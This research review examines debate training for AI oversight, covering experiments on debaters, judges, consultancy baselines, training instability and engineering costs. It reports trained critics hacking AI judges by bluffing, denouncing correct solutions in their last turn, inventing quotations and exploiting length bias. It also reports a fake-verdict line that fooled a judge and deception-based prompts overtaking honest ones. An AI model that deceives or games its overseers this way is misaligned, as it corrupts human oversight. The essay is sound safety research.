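| Proposer from step 200, critic from step 100 | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Proposer from step 300, critic from step 200 | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Proposer from step 300, critic from step 100 | 78% | 35% | 50% |

Only the match between distant versions distinguishes progress from a circle.

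Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to examine a debate training run with a 100-word limit for the critic, matching each version against opponents from 5 percent earlier and 5 percent later in the run. Later proposers did better against the same critic for roughly the first 40 percent of training, as did later critics against the same proposer for roughly the first 25 percent. After those points, neither pattern was consistent, and they saw no clear cycling.

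The comparisons covered only near neighbours, so the early gains could in principle have been part of a slow cycle. But the proposer's accuracy also rose until about the 40 percent mark, which a cycle would not explain. After that point, the players no longer beat their neighbours, as they would have in a slow cycle. Most likely, both players learned and then stopped.

Cross-play requires extra debates but no extra training. With 20 saved versions of each player, matching each version only with opponents from the same save or one save before or after takes 58 pairings, while matching every proposer with every critic takes 400. Cross-play cannot detect judge hacking, because the same judge decides every match. A critic that beats old proposers more often may have become better at finding errors or better at bluffing. To tell which, researchers need to check the judge's verdicts on problems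 with known answers.

### How critics came to dominate

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to bluff. It attacked solutions in harsh, emotive language and called them incomplete or inadequate even when they were correct. It also exploited having the last turn in the four-turn format by approving the solution in its first critique and denouncing it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

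After about 50 steps of the four-turn run, the small Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. When Wells and colleagues used the debaters' original model as the judge, the decline was slower and less severe. These results come from a single random seed. The researchers blame the game's rules, because the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution and also has the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would fix the problem or just lead the critic to trick the judge in a subtler way.

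Surprisingly, the proposer's solutions kept getting better, probably because each solution's reward is compared only with those of other solutions to the same question. This limits the damage from a judge that is too harsh on everything. If harsh critiques cut a correct solution's chance of acceptance from 90 to 40 percent and a wrong one's from 50 to 10 percent, the correct solution still gets a higher reward on average. The proposer loses its training signal only if the judge rejects nearly everything or stops favouring correct solutions.

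In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers now think that players trained through debate will probably hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

Word limits reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. They pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. With the highest limit, 150 words, critics used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy held steady.

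The judge's ability also mattered. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge.

This may partly explain why the critic did more damage in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Their 768-token cap allowed a critique of over 500 words, several times DeepMind's highest limit, and their main judge was a small model. But the two experiments also differed in their problems, debaters and turn order, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

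### A prover that barely learned

Guan and Hou report a different kind of failure in prover–estimator debate. Their abstract says the agents settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving up on informative play. Their measurements support the more modest conclusion that the prover hardly learned anything.

Guan and Hou trained for up to 100 iterations and updated the prover on every fifth, so it received about 20 updates. Its average reward stayed mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its outputs had moved, remained almost flat. They write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The prover had barely changed, so it could not have learned much about exploiting the estimator.

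The estimator did little better, even though it trained directly on the oracle's verdicts. Its accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend. Its Brier score (the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, 0 or 1) avoided some of the worst values seen without training but never improved steadily. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter run, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although its prompt included the whole passage. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to break down. The rewards were also noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

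Besides the 1-billion-parameter model, Guan and Hou tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the prover's reward hovered near zero with both larger models. The largest run used 200 gigabytes of GPU memory and took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because a game can reward honesty in equilibrium without giving gradient-based training a way to reach that equilibrium.

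That may be true, but the experiment does not establish it. Even the largest model was small by current standards, the runs were short, and Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and poor decompositions among their limitations. None of the models played well enough for the game's incentives to matter, so the experiment shows that a weak model may never begin to learn the game, but not what a capable prover would learn. As a next step, they propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, freezing it while the prover learns, and only then training both together.

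### Remedies and what they cost

**Word limits.** Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with no limit on the solution. The prompt gives the limit, and the model loses reward in proportion to the excess. Training curves and peaks were similar for all three limits, so the exact number doesn't seem to need fine tuning within this range.

The restriction may leave the critic without room to explain a subtle error. This could be a much bigger problem for a long program whose fault lies in how several parts interact than for a mathematics problem with one final answer, where pointing out a single decisive mistake is often enough. Kenton and colleagues say it is essential to find a less restrictive way to balance the game. They tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but the results were no better than those of the single-agent baseline.

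DeepMind cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value. The smaller updates give each player more time to adapt to the other, but they slow training. The researchers don't report a debate run at the original rate, so it is unclear whether the full cut was necessary.

**A separate average for each role.** Some roles are easier to win from than others, and training has to correct for that. Liu and colleagues do so with role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game:

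b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R

A = R − b

Here R is the reward from the latest game, b is the running average, and A is the advantage, which determines whether training makes the model's output more or less likely. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. With a shared average of zero, an ordinary game would count as a success for the first player and a failure for the second. Keeping a separate average for each player avoids this.

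Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps on eight H100 GPUs, with 128 samples per step. This took about 25 hours for the 4-billion-parameter model, or 200 GPU-hours. When they removed the separate averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 percent. The size of its updates fluctuated wildly and then dropped to nearly zero. The paper dates this collapse to within 100 steps in one place and after 200 in another. With separate averages, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Keeping them adds almost no overhead, since the program only has to store one extra number per role and game.

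Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out what a shared average does in teams of cooperating models. Under GRPO, the expected squared size of player k's updates is roughly proportional to

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ_k and σ_k² are the mean and variance of that player's rewards, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance for all players pooled. The ratio can become very large when a player's rewards are far from the pooled mean, and the updates then spike. Normalising each player's rewards separately sets the ratio to 1, and in experiments by Feng and colleagues it removed most of the spikes. *MARSHAL* (2025) uses the same kind of normalisation to stabilise self-play in strategy games.

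Their formula gives a different result for debate. If the proposer's mean reward is m, the critic's is 1 − m, and both have variance v. When both speak equally often, the pooled mean is ½ and the pooled variance is v + (m − ½)². The ratio is then exactly 1 for both players, so a shared average doesn't make the updates larger, but it does make them noisier. If the critic wins 90 percent of debates on yes-or-no verdicts, v is 0.09 and (m − ½)² is 0.16, so about 64 percent of the squared size of the updates reflects only which role the model was playing.

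Wells and colleagues already used separate averages, and small tests suggested that they helped, but the critic still learned to bluff. Separate averages correct for an uneven game, but they can't make a judge harder to fool. Liu and colleagues didn't face this problem because the rules of their games determine the winner.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) used one model as both question-writer and solver, because training against a separate adversary has a reputation for instability. But with shared weights, problems in one role can spread to the others. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write questions, answer them and judge the results. With poor prompts and settings, the question-writer could end up asking only for open-ended writing, which made the whole model worse on most benchmarks.

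Chen and colleagues prevented this mainly by discarding questions that the judge scored below 0.7 out of 1. Without this filter, average accuracy at the end of training was 56.2 percent instead of 59.9. Their training continued to help for more than 250 steps, whereas the gains reported for an earlier system, R-Zero, covered 45 steps for its solver and 15 for its question-writer. Debate researchers usually start with a fixed set of questions, so they avoid this particular risk.

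**Older opponents.** To prevent cycling, game researchers use fictitious self-play, in which a player trains against a mixture of all its earlier versions. This wastes many games on opponents too weak for the player to learn anything from. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a refinement that weights the choice of opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the player's chance of winning. An evenly matched opponent gets a weight of 0.25, and one that loses 95 percent of the time gets about 0.05.

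Kenton and colleagues trained only against the current opponent and saw no clear cycling, so training against past opponents as well may be unnecessary for short debates. Cycling could still appear in longer or more open-ended training. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies it in earlier methods that train question-writers and solvers together. The same kinds of question returned in later iterations because those methods enforced variety only within a single batch.

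Arnesen and colleagues largely avoided the problem of an opponent that keeps changing by training offline, on debates from a model that changed only once. Pooling the data from both training rounds also made cycling between strategies less likely. But the hope behind debate is that both sides will keep finding and correcting each other's weaknesses, and two rounds give them little opportunity to do so.

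Models also learn less from older data, even without an opponent. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained single models to act in simple environments and varied how many updates they made before collecting new attempts. Models that received new data after every update learned faster and did better on unfamiliar tasks than those that reused each batch five or ten times.

### How much of the instability comes from debate

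The same project shows that training can also collapse without an opponent. Wang and colleagues trained models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on four tasks: choosing between gambles, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and shopping on a simulated website. On the gambling task and Sokoban, the models improved at first and then fell into repetitive, formulaic reasoning, which the researchers call the Echo Trap. The average length of the reasoning in Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained without separate averages. The gambling task takes only one turn, so collapse doesn't require a long interaction. Training did not collapse on the shopping task, where the model started out well.

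One warning sign was a sharp drop in the spread of rewards between attempts, which came at step 40 of one Frozen Lake run, about 50 steps before the average reward fell. To explain this, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGEN-2* that when all attempts at a question earn about the same reward, the task contributes very little to the update. By their analysis, the size of that contribution is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward. The rest of the update comes from terms that developers add to keep the outputs varied and close to the original model's. These terms push in the same way whatever the question, so the model drifts towards reasoning that sounds varied but would fit any question.

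Entropy, the usual measure of variety, doesn't detect this. The researchers instead tested how well the model could match a piece of reasoning to the question that produced it. Across their runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is moderate, but the test doesn't require an answer key. In a debate, it could show whether critiques still depend on the solutions they attack, and it should detect text like the interchangeable denunciations that Wells and colleagues observed.

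This explanation also suggests how domination could lead to collapse. A critic that wins nearly every debate removes the variance in reward that both players learn from, so an unbalanced game could end with both debaters making empty arguments. Nobody has tested this in debate training. If it is right, one existing remedy is to train only on questions where the rewards vary. On Frozen Lake, discarding the half of the data with the least varied rewards prevented collapse entirely in runs with PPO. In the later experiments, filtering reduced the time per step by 26 to 41 percent and improved average performance for every model and algorithm tested. The same filter would work for both debaters, because their rewards, r and 1 − r, have the same variance.

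These experiments make it hard to blame collapse on debate, although they used models with at most 7 billion parameters and researchers don't agree on the cause. *T$^2$PO* (2026), for instance, attributes collapse to inefficient exploration and stabilises training by controlling how much a model reasons when it is uncertain. However, opponents that keep changing, cycling, and a critic that dominates are problems that do require a second player.

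A critic can learn slowly even when its opponent isn't changing. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a frozen model, using the correct answers to determine its reward. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

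A model trained alone faces the same judge, but no critic exposes its mistakes. In DeepMind's single-agent runs, solution quality peaked and then fell, while in the four debate runs with restricted critics it stayed near its peak. On those mathematics problems, adding a critic made training harder to set up but steadier once the researchers had balanced the game.

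## Engineering effort: what had to be built first

Engineering effort here means the work needed before a debate run can give an interpretable result, including building the game. If the debaters ramble, the judge agrees with whoever speaks, or the answer key is wrong, the run will still use its full compute budget, but nobody will know what its results mean.

A team does some of the engineering work only once, such as writing the code that passes speeches between players. It has to repeat other work for every new task, mainly finding suitable questions. Training a single agent on a judge's verdicts would also require much of this work, so only the extra work is due to debate. The Anthropic, NYU and DeepMind teams don't report how many hours their staff spent, so the extra hours and salary costs are unknown.

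### Debaters that can argue

Anthropic's first attempts at debate, before 2023, failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. So Anthropic reduced each debate to one opening statement per side, which was cheap but removed the back-and-forth that debate is supposed to provide.

The NYU researchers had more trouble because they used open models. They first tried Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were so wordy that they often ran out of tokens before reaching their main argument, and their arguments were vague. When asked to debate, the models imitated school debaters, even saying "Good morning, judge". Fine-tuning on only 102 transcripts of human debates made them noticeably briefer, more combative and better at using evidence.

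Before any self-play in the final experiment, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,574 speeches. Of these, 564 came from 97 debates between people and 2,010 from 335 debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They mixed in 1,716 general instruction-following examples so that the model would keep this ability. This is a small training job, since two passes over the data in batches of 16 take about 540 updates.

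Collecting the human transcripts took much more work, and an earlier NYU project had already done it. In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman calls that project "a fairly intensive many-month effort". Julian Michael, one of the NYU researchers, says in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of the university's debate team. Neither gives a budget or a number of hours.

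Arnesen and colleagues prepared their consultant in the same way, with 2,530 speeches and 1,686 instruction examples, so this fine-tuning is not a reason to prefer consultancy to debate. Newer models may not need this step. Kenton and colleagues started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and gave it a prompt for each role. Wells and colleagues also relied on prompts, and neither team describes fine-tuning on debate transcripts.

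Long training can also make the wording of the prompts less important. Kenton and colleagues tried one critic prompt that asked for honesty and another that asked for the strongest possible case against the solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way under both. When they told a proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction. The starting behaviour probably matters much more in a short run or one that starts with a weak model.

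### A usable judge

The NYU researchers wanted a judge weaker than their debaters but couldn't find one that worked. Khan and colleagues, who had prompted models to debate the same stories, found that Llama 2 70B judged no better than chance and GPT-3.5 only slightly better. NYU's informal tests of other small models gave similar results.

GPT-4-Turbo was accurate enough, but its stated confidence was a poor guide to how often it was right, which matters when confidence is the reward. It also too often ruled in favor of a lone consultant, and it was easy to trick. When the researchers ended a speech for the wrong answer with a line imitating the judge's verdict, its error rate rose by 10 percentage points.

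Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. They trained it to predict the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges, about 10 percent of whom had picked the wrong answer. In preliminary work, they had also tried training it on the correct answers, but human verdicts gave better calibration, probably because they include degrees of confidence. The tuned model learned to write out a percentage, but the probability it assigned to each debater's name was the best-calibrated figure.

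In the preliminary version, this tuning lowered the judge's Brier score from 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50 percent, to 0.17. It also made the fake-verdict trick ineffective. The final judge's calibration was close to ideal. (Whether debate training then made its verdicts more accurate is a separate question.)

Very little of this work is specific to debate. A judge that agrees with its only speaker is mainly a problem for consultancy, and Arnesen and colleagues wanted to fix it to give debate a tougher baseline. The judge's confidence would also need to be calibrated if it were used to train a single agent.

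Kenton and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as the judge and averaged eight verdicts, which takes more compute but gives a graded reward without the work of calibrating the judge's confidence. The reward is noisy. If the judge would accept a solution half the time, the average of eight independent verdicts has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Their single-agent baseline also used eight verdicts, so the extra compute isn't specific to debate either.

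An off-the-shelf judge still needs a good prompt, because a bad one can distort the comparison between debate and consultancy. Elasky and colleagues removed instructions that told a Qwen judge to be sceptical of the proposer and to check its work independently. Consultancy's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while debate's rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. Nearly half of debate's apparent advantage had come from a prompt that handicapped consultancy.

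The simpler prompt was not better for every judge. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it lowered the scores, and the share of debate verdicts that the program could parse fell from over 99 percent to 87 percent. Prompts therefore need to be tested for each judge and each format, and the baseline prompts need as much care as the debate prompts. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that they worked harder on their debate prompts than on their consultancy prompts.

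### Quotations and long stories

When the judge can't see the passage, a debater can win by inventing quotations. Anthropic's checking program marked a quotation "unverified" even for an innocent copying error, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could quote the whole passage, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training, so Anthropic didn't need to add a limit.

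The debaters also had to read the whole story, but Llama3-8B could handle only about 8,000 tokens, which was too few. Arnesen and colleagues used a version that the company GradientAI had already extended to 262,000 tokens.

A consultant needs the same quotation checks and long context, so these aren't extra engineering work for debate. Neither is needed when the judge can see the whole problem, as in the 2026 mathematics experiments.

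### Cheap trials before training

Because reinforcement learning is expensive, researchers first test a debate game by prompting models. Anthropic set three conditions in advance for moving on to training. The debater had to argue sensibly for both right and wrong answers, without refusing to defend the wrong ones. Best-of-N selection had to raise the debater's win rate. The judge had to do better after reading a debate than after seeing only the question and the two answers. To keep the trials simple, the researchers tested each argument against a dummy opponent that only stated its answer. The results were good enough to proceed.

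Wells and colleagues used similar trials to adjust their prompts until the proposer's reward tracked the correctness of its solutions. But these trials show only how a model behaves before training, so they did not reveal the critic's last-turn trick, which emerged during training.

Some choices can only be tested by training, so Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of DPO for each of four ways of turning the judge's confidence into a training target. They also ran short searches to choose other settings, including a separate search for the consultant.

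Debate takes more trial and error than single-agent training, because someone has to decide who speaks when, what each player sees and what counts as winning. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same project as their paper, describes a game with two proposers that they abandoned. If the judge scores each debater only on its final answer, neither has a reason to engage with the other. Wells and colleagues found that two proposers often gave essentially the same solution and then agreed or argued about trivial details. The search for a workable game adds engineering work, and nobody has measured how much.

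### Questions with reliable answers and room to improve

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether the proposer or the judge has improved, even though debate training itself doesn't use those answers. The questions also have to be hard enough that the model doesn't already solve nearly all of them, because otherwise no training method could raise its score much.

Few datasets meet both conditions. Elasky and colleagues dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many of their labels were wrong. They dropped ZebraLogic, the original ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves and HumanEval+ because their models already scored as high as the labels allowed. They kept five datasets and had to improve the labels of one.

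Elasky and colleagues found that errors in BigCodeBench's tasks and tests had made debate seem to worsen the judge's accuracy in early experiments. The benchmark contains 1,140 Python tasks, each graded by automatic tests. With debate, the judge approved 90 percent of the programs labeled wrong by the tests, compared with 30 percent when it saw only the program. One test, for example, required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote code that avoided the clash, and the judge correctly approved it, but the test failed it.

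The researchers then audited the whole benchmark. Language models read a debate about each task, together with its description, tests and reference solution, and flagged problems in 646 tasks. After further review, the researchers revised 768 tasks, excluded four and left 368 unchanged. They ran every proposed test against the reference solution and rejected any test that the solution failed. They also sampled ten faults that users had reported publicly, nine of which the audit had found independently.

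Elasky and colleagues argue that such faults hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by pointing to them. Their argument is most convincing for ambiguous questions, which give the critic something to argue about during training, like the quibbles over whether a number could be complex. Debate therefore needs more carefully worded questions than single-agent training does. In DeepMind's training runs, however, the answer key didn't affect the reward, so a wrong label would distort only the measurements, and would do so for every method.

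The dataset also has to leave the model room to improve at more than one skill. Kenton and colleagues wanted problems on which the model could still improve at both solving and criticising. They used a proprietary dataset, which outside groups can't reuse. Wells and colleagues kept only the harder questions from MATH, but even these were too easy for their model. They ended by asking readers to suggest better datasets.

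Mathematics problems with a single final answer are easy to grade, but a critic can approve a correct answer without checking the step on which it depends. Elasky and colleagues saw this happen in pilot debates. They left such problems out of the paper, though their later post includes three sets of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed solution can still have the right final answer, so a critic or judge who finds the flaw may have to solve the problem anyway. That removes some of the advantage of checking over solving.

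Researchers also have to find new, harder data as models improve. In 2023, Bowman presented GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the harder test that debate research needed. GPT-4 with web search scored 39 percent on it, and Bowman thought full demonstrations with AI debaters would have to wait for better models. Less than three years later, Elasky and colleagues listed graduate-level science among the things models could already do.

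The quantity of training data matters as well. Anthropic called the lack of tasks and data its biggest bottleneck. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth, the models in their single-agent runs learned the training questions faster but did worse on new ones.

### The training code

Training a single agent with an AI judge already requires code to sample solutions, send them to the judge, read the verdicts and penalise badly formatted output. Debate also requires code to give each role its own prompt, pass speeches between the players, hide each player's private reasoning from the others and track which reward belongs to which role. If debates have several turns, the program must also branch each debate and play every branch to the end. Word limits and matches between different saved versions of the players require still more code.

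Kenton and colleagues say that debate "does add software complexity to the codebase", but they don't say how much code they added or how long it took. Most of that code should work for any task that uses the same game, so most of the effort is needed only once.

Later groups can avoid some of this engineering work. Elasky and colleagues built on the code that Arnesen and colleagues released, though they had to extend it substantially. They have since released their own version, with prompts, settings and saved outputs. It runs and scores debates but doesn't train models on them, and Arnesen and colleagues' code trains with DPO, not online reinforcement learning. For online training, Wells and colleagues first rented Thinking Machines' training service, so they didn't have to run their own hardware. They later moved off it to make training cheaper and faster, which presumably meant doing some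 of that work themselves.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael predicted that competitive results would take as much investment as companies put into training on human feedback, with many people in the loop. DeepMind's 2026 experiment trained without human judges, so the prediction that many people would be needed now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. It could still hold for tasks without an answer key, where researchers would need people to check whether the judge was right.

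## Judge accuracy gained in the 2023 and 2024 experiments

In the Anthropic and NYU experiments, the dataset supplied the answers, so training the debaters was useful only if it made the judge right more often. Both teams measured the judge's accuracy and how often the trained debaters won, and it is easy to mistake a higher win rate for higher accuracy.

### Winning more debates without informing the judge

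*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) formally defines win rate and judge accuracy. A debater's win rate against an opponent is the share of questions on which the judge picks the debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, the debaters swap sides and the experimenters average the results. They measure judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same debater. Unlike win rate, judge accuracy can't be computed without an answer key.

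When a model debates its own copy, a skill that helps both sides equally doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose two copies of an untrained model debate, and the judge picks the correct answer 70 percent of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. Training then gives the model a confident tone that triples the odds for whichever side uses it. Against the untrained model, the trained one wins 87.5 percent of debates when it defends the correct answer and 56 percent when it defends the wrong one, an average of 72 percent. But when two trained copies debate each other, both use the confident tone, and the judge still picks the correct answer 70 percent of the time.

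Suppose the model learns in a different run to find better evidence in the passage. This triples the odds for the correct answer but raises the odds for the wrong one by only half, because the passage contains less evidence for it. This model helps the judge far more than the one with the confident tone, even though it wins less often.

| What the model learned (invented figures) | Win rate against the untrained model | Judge accuracy in self-play |
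|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| A confident tone | 72% | 70% |
| Finding evidence | 63% | 82% |

A debater can also learn tricks that help mainly the wrong side. In Anthropic's first runs, where only the debater learned, it began its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the right answer might look correct at first glance, then claimed that the passage supported its own answer. The judge favored arguments that opened this way, regardless of the evidence that followed.

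Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters help a judge. They compared 20 debaters of different strengths, which were prompted rather than trained to win, on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. They rated the debaters by Elo, the chess system that converts wins and losses into a single score. Higher-rated debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and the judge was more accurate with them. A GPT-4-Turbo judge reached 76 percent accuracy with the strongest debaters, against 48 percent with no arguments. However, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

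These results made debate training look promising, but they don't show that it would work. The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which model it used, and a better model might help a judge for reasons other than its skill at winning debates.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, varied the debater's prompt instead of the model. They held tournaments between prompts, discarded the losers and had a language model write variations on the winners. Elo rating and judge accuracy correlated at 0.89, but that figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model and only ten questions. The researchers also deliberately kept one group of prompts inept, which would produce a strong correlation almost by itself. In a run with 100 questions, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts based on deception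 overtook them in the last two.

### Anthropic's gain came from training the judge

Anthropic tested its judge on 500 questions held out of training. It also tested a "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
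| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Both judges trained on the correct answers to the same questions. If the judge that saw the arguments had improved only by learning what right answers tend to look like, the blind judge should have improved too, and it didn't. So the judge that saw the arguments must have become better at using them.

But the judge's learning explains this rise. Each figure in the second column is the accuracy of one version of the judge, averaged over debaters of all strengths, from the untrained model to the most trained one with best-of-N selection. If every version judged the same set of debaters, as seems to have happened, the 4.6-point difference between the first and last rows measures what the judge learned, and debater training doesn't directly contribute to it.

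Measuring the effect of debater training requires keeping the judge fixed and checking whether it becomes more accurate as the debaters improve. Anthropic plotted this for each version of the judge and found no strong effect. Radhakrishnan doubted that the result counted much against debate and thought the models of the time were probably too weak.

Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, and best-of-N selection improved them further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the trained debaters chose better evidence and lines of argument. The judge may also have learned more from these arguments than from weaker ones. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to train a second judge on arguments from a debater that didn't learn.

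Judge accuracy was also much lower when one debater was more skilled than the other, though the judge from step 50 was noticeably better at resisting a stronger debater that argued for the wrong answer. Self-play doesn't reveal this weakness because it always pairs equally skilled debaters.

The 2023 experiment showed that training can make a model win more debates and that a judge can learn to evaluate debates better. It provided no clear evidence that training the debaters makes the judge more accurate. Anthropic also didn't train a consultant, which argues without an opponent, for comparison. Even a clear gain in accuracy therefore could not have shown whether the debaters needed an opponent to learn to help the judge.

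### Four points at NYU

Arnesen and colleagues fixed the judge before debater training began and never tuned it on their own debaters' speeches, so any later change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters.

The evaluation used 433 questions from the hard subset of QuALITY. The fully trained debater won 82.5 percent of its debates against the starting model, which had only been trained to imitate existing debates. On average against all saved versions, the starting model won 31 percent of debates and the fully trained one won 67 percent. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the starting model (p < 10⁻⁶). This was the first published evidence that training language models to win debates makes a judge more accurate.

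A four-point rise in accuracy on 433 questions is about 17 questions. If the judge had given one verdict per question and all 17 changes had been improvements, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about once in 65,000 tries, far more often than once in a million. The test presumably reached its small p-value by pooling several debates on each question or several versions of the debater. Pooling makes it very unlikely that the rise was luck in which speeches were sampled, but it adds less confidence that the rise would be as large on other questions.

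We would expect a win rate of 82.5 percent and a gain of only 4 points in judge accuracy if most of the debater's new skill helped both sides equally. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. At NYU, a debater won a question if the judge's confidence in its side, averaged over both assignments of sides, was above 50 percent, so a debater that was slightly more convincing on nearly every question would win nearly every time.

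### Three kinds of consultancy, and what is left for debate

Some of debate's accuracy may come from training against an opponent, and some from simply letting the judge hear two sides. Arnesen and colleagues used three baselines to separate these effects. All three use the same consultant, which was trained to persuade a judge who heard nobody else.

In **single consultancy**, the consultant defends one answer in two speeches, the second adding to the first. The judge then states the probability that this answer is correct. The experimenters run every question for both answers and average the two results, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent.

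In **ensembled consultancy**, the experimenters instead average the judge's two probabilities before counting the verdict. Suppose the judge assigns 80 percent to answer A after reading the case for A, and 70 percent to answer B after reading the case for B. The second reading implies 30 percent for A, so the average is 55 percent and the verdict is A. If A is correct, the judge would get one verdict right and one wrong under single consultancy, but gets the single verdict right under ensembled consultancy.

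In **double consultancy**, the judge reads both cases in one transcript and gives one verdict.

In debate, unlike double consultancy, the debaters trained against an opponent and can read the opponent's first speech before writing their second. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all saved versions of the models, was as follows.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
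| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer, read separately |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases side by side |
| Debate | 77% | Training against an opponent, and a chance to reply |

The first step adds 4 points by correcting for a judge who trusts consultants too much or too little, and by letting strong evidence on one side outweigh weak evidence on the other. The second adds 3 points by letting the judge compare the two cases directly. Neither step involves adversarial training. A developer could get both gains by asking a single trained consultant to argue both sides and showing the judge the two cases together.

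That leaves about 2 of the 9 points for everything specific to debate. The true figure may be smaller, because rounding widens the gap. Arnesen and colleagues also report results separately for easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if their untrained debater defended the correct answer when free to choose a side, which it did 66 percent of the time. Weighting the easy and hard results by their shares gives accuracies of 75.3 percent for double consultancy and 76.8 percent for debate, a difference of about 1.5 points.

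Nearly all of that difference comes from the hard questions, which the debater itself would have answered wrong. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5 percent of the time with debate and 82.2 percent with double consultancy. On hard ones, it was right 65.7 percent of the time with debate and 62.0 percent with double consultancy. The larger gain on hard questions is encouraging for debate, since those are the ones for which people want oversight. With debate, the judge also got most of the hard questions right without having seen the story. However, it was a much stronger model than the debater, which had trained to defend answers rather than choose them.

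The averages might understate what training achieved, because they include early versions that had hardly been trained. A separate experiment with one speech per side is a better test of the adversarial objective. Without replies, a debate and a double consultancy are identical at evaluation, and the models differ mainly in the reward they were trained on. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant except against the last version of the consultant, so the consultant may have been catching up.

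### What the debaters learned that the consultants did not

Arnesen and colleagues put more weight on trends than on averages. If better debaters keep making the judge more accurate and better consultants don't, a 2-point gap could become much larger with stronger models. In the two-turn experiments, debate was the only protocol with a significant upward trend. The consultant learned to persuade, raising the judge's rate of agreement from 36 to 50 percent, but the judge was no more accurate with the final consultant than with the first.

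The judge was no less accurate either, whereas Khan and colleagues had seen accuracy decline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael attributes that decline partly to the earlier judge, which accepted consultants' answers around 90 percent of the time. With a calibrated judge, the consultants became more persuasive without making the judge less accurate.

The speeches changed in ways that fit this account. The final debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the starting model. The final consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98 percent of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first. Unsupported claims look weak against an opponent who has good quotations, but a consultant faces no opponent.

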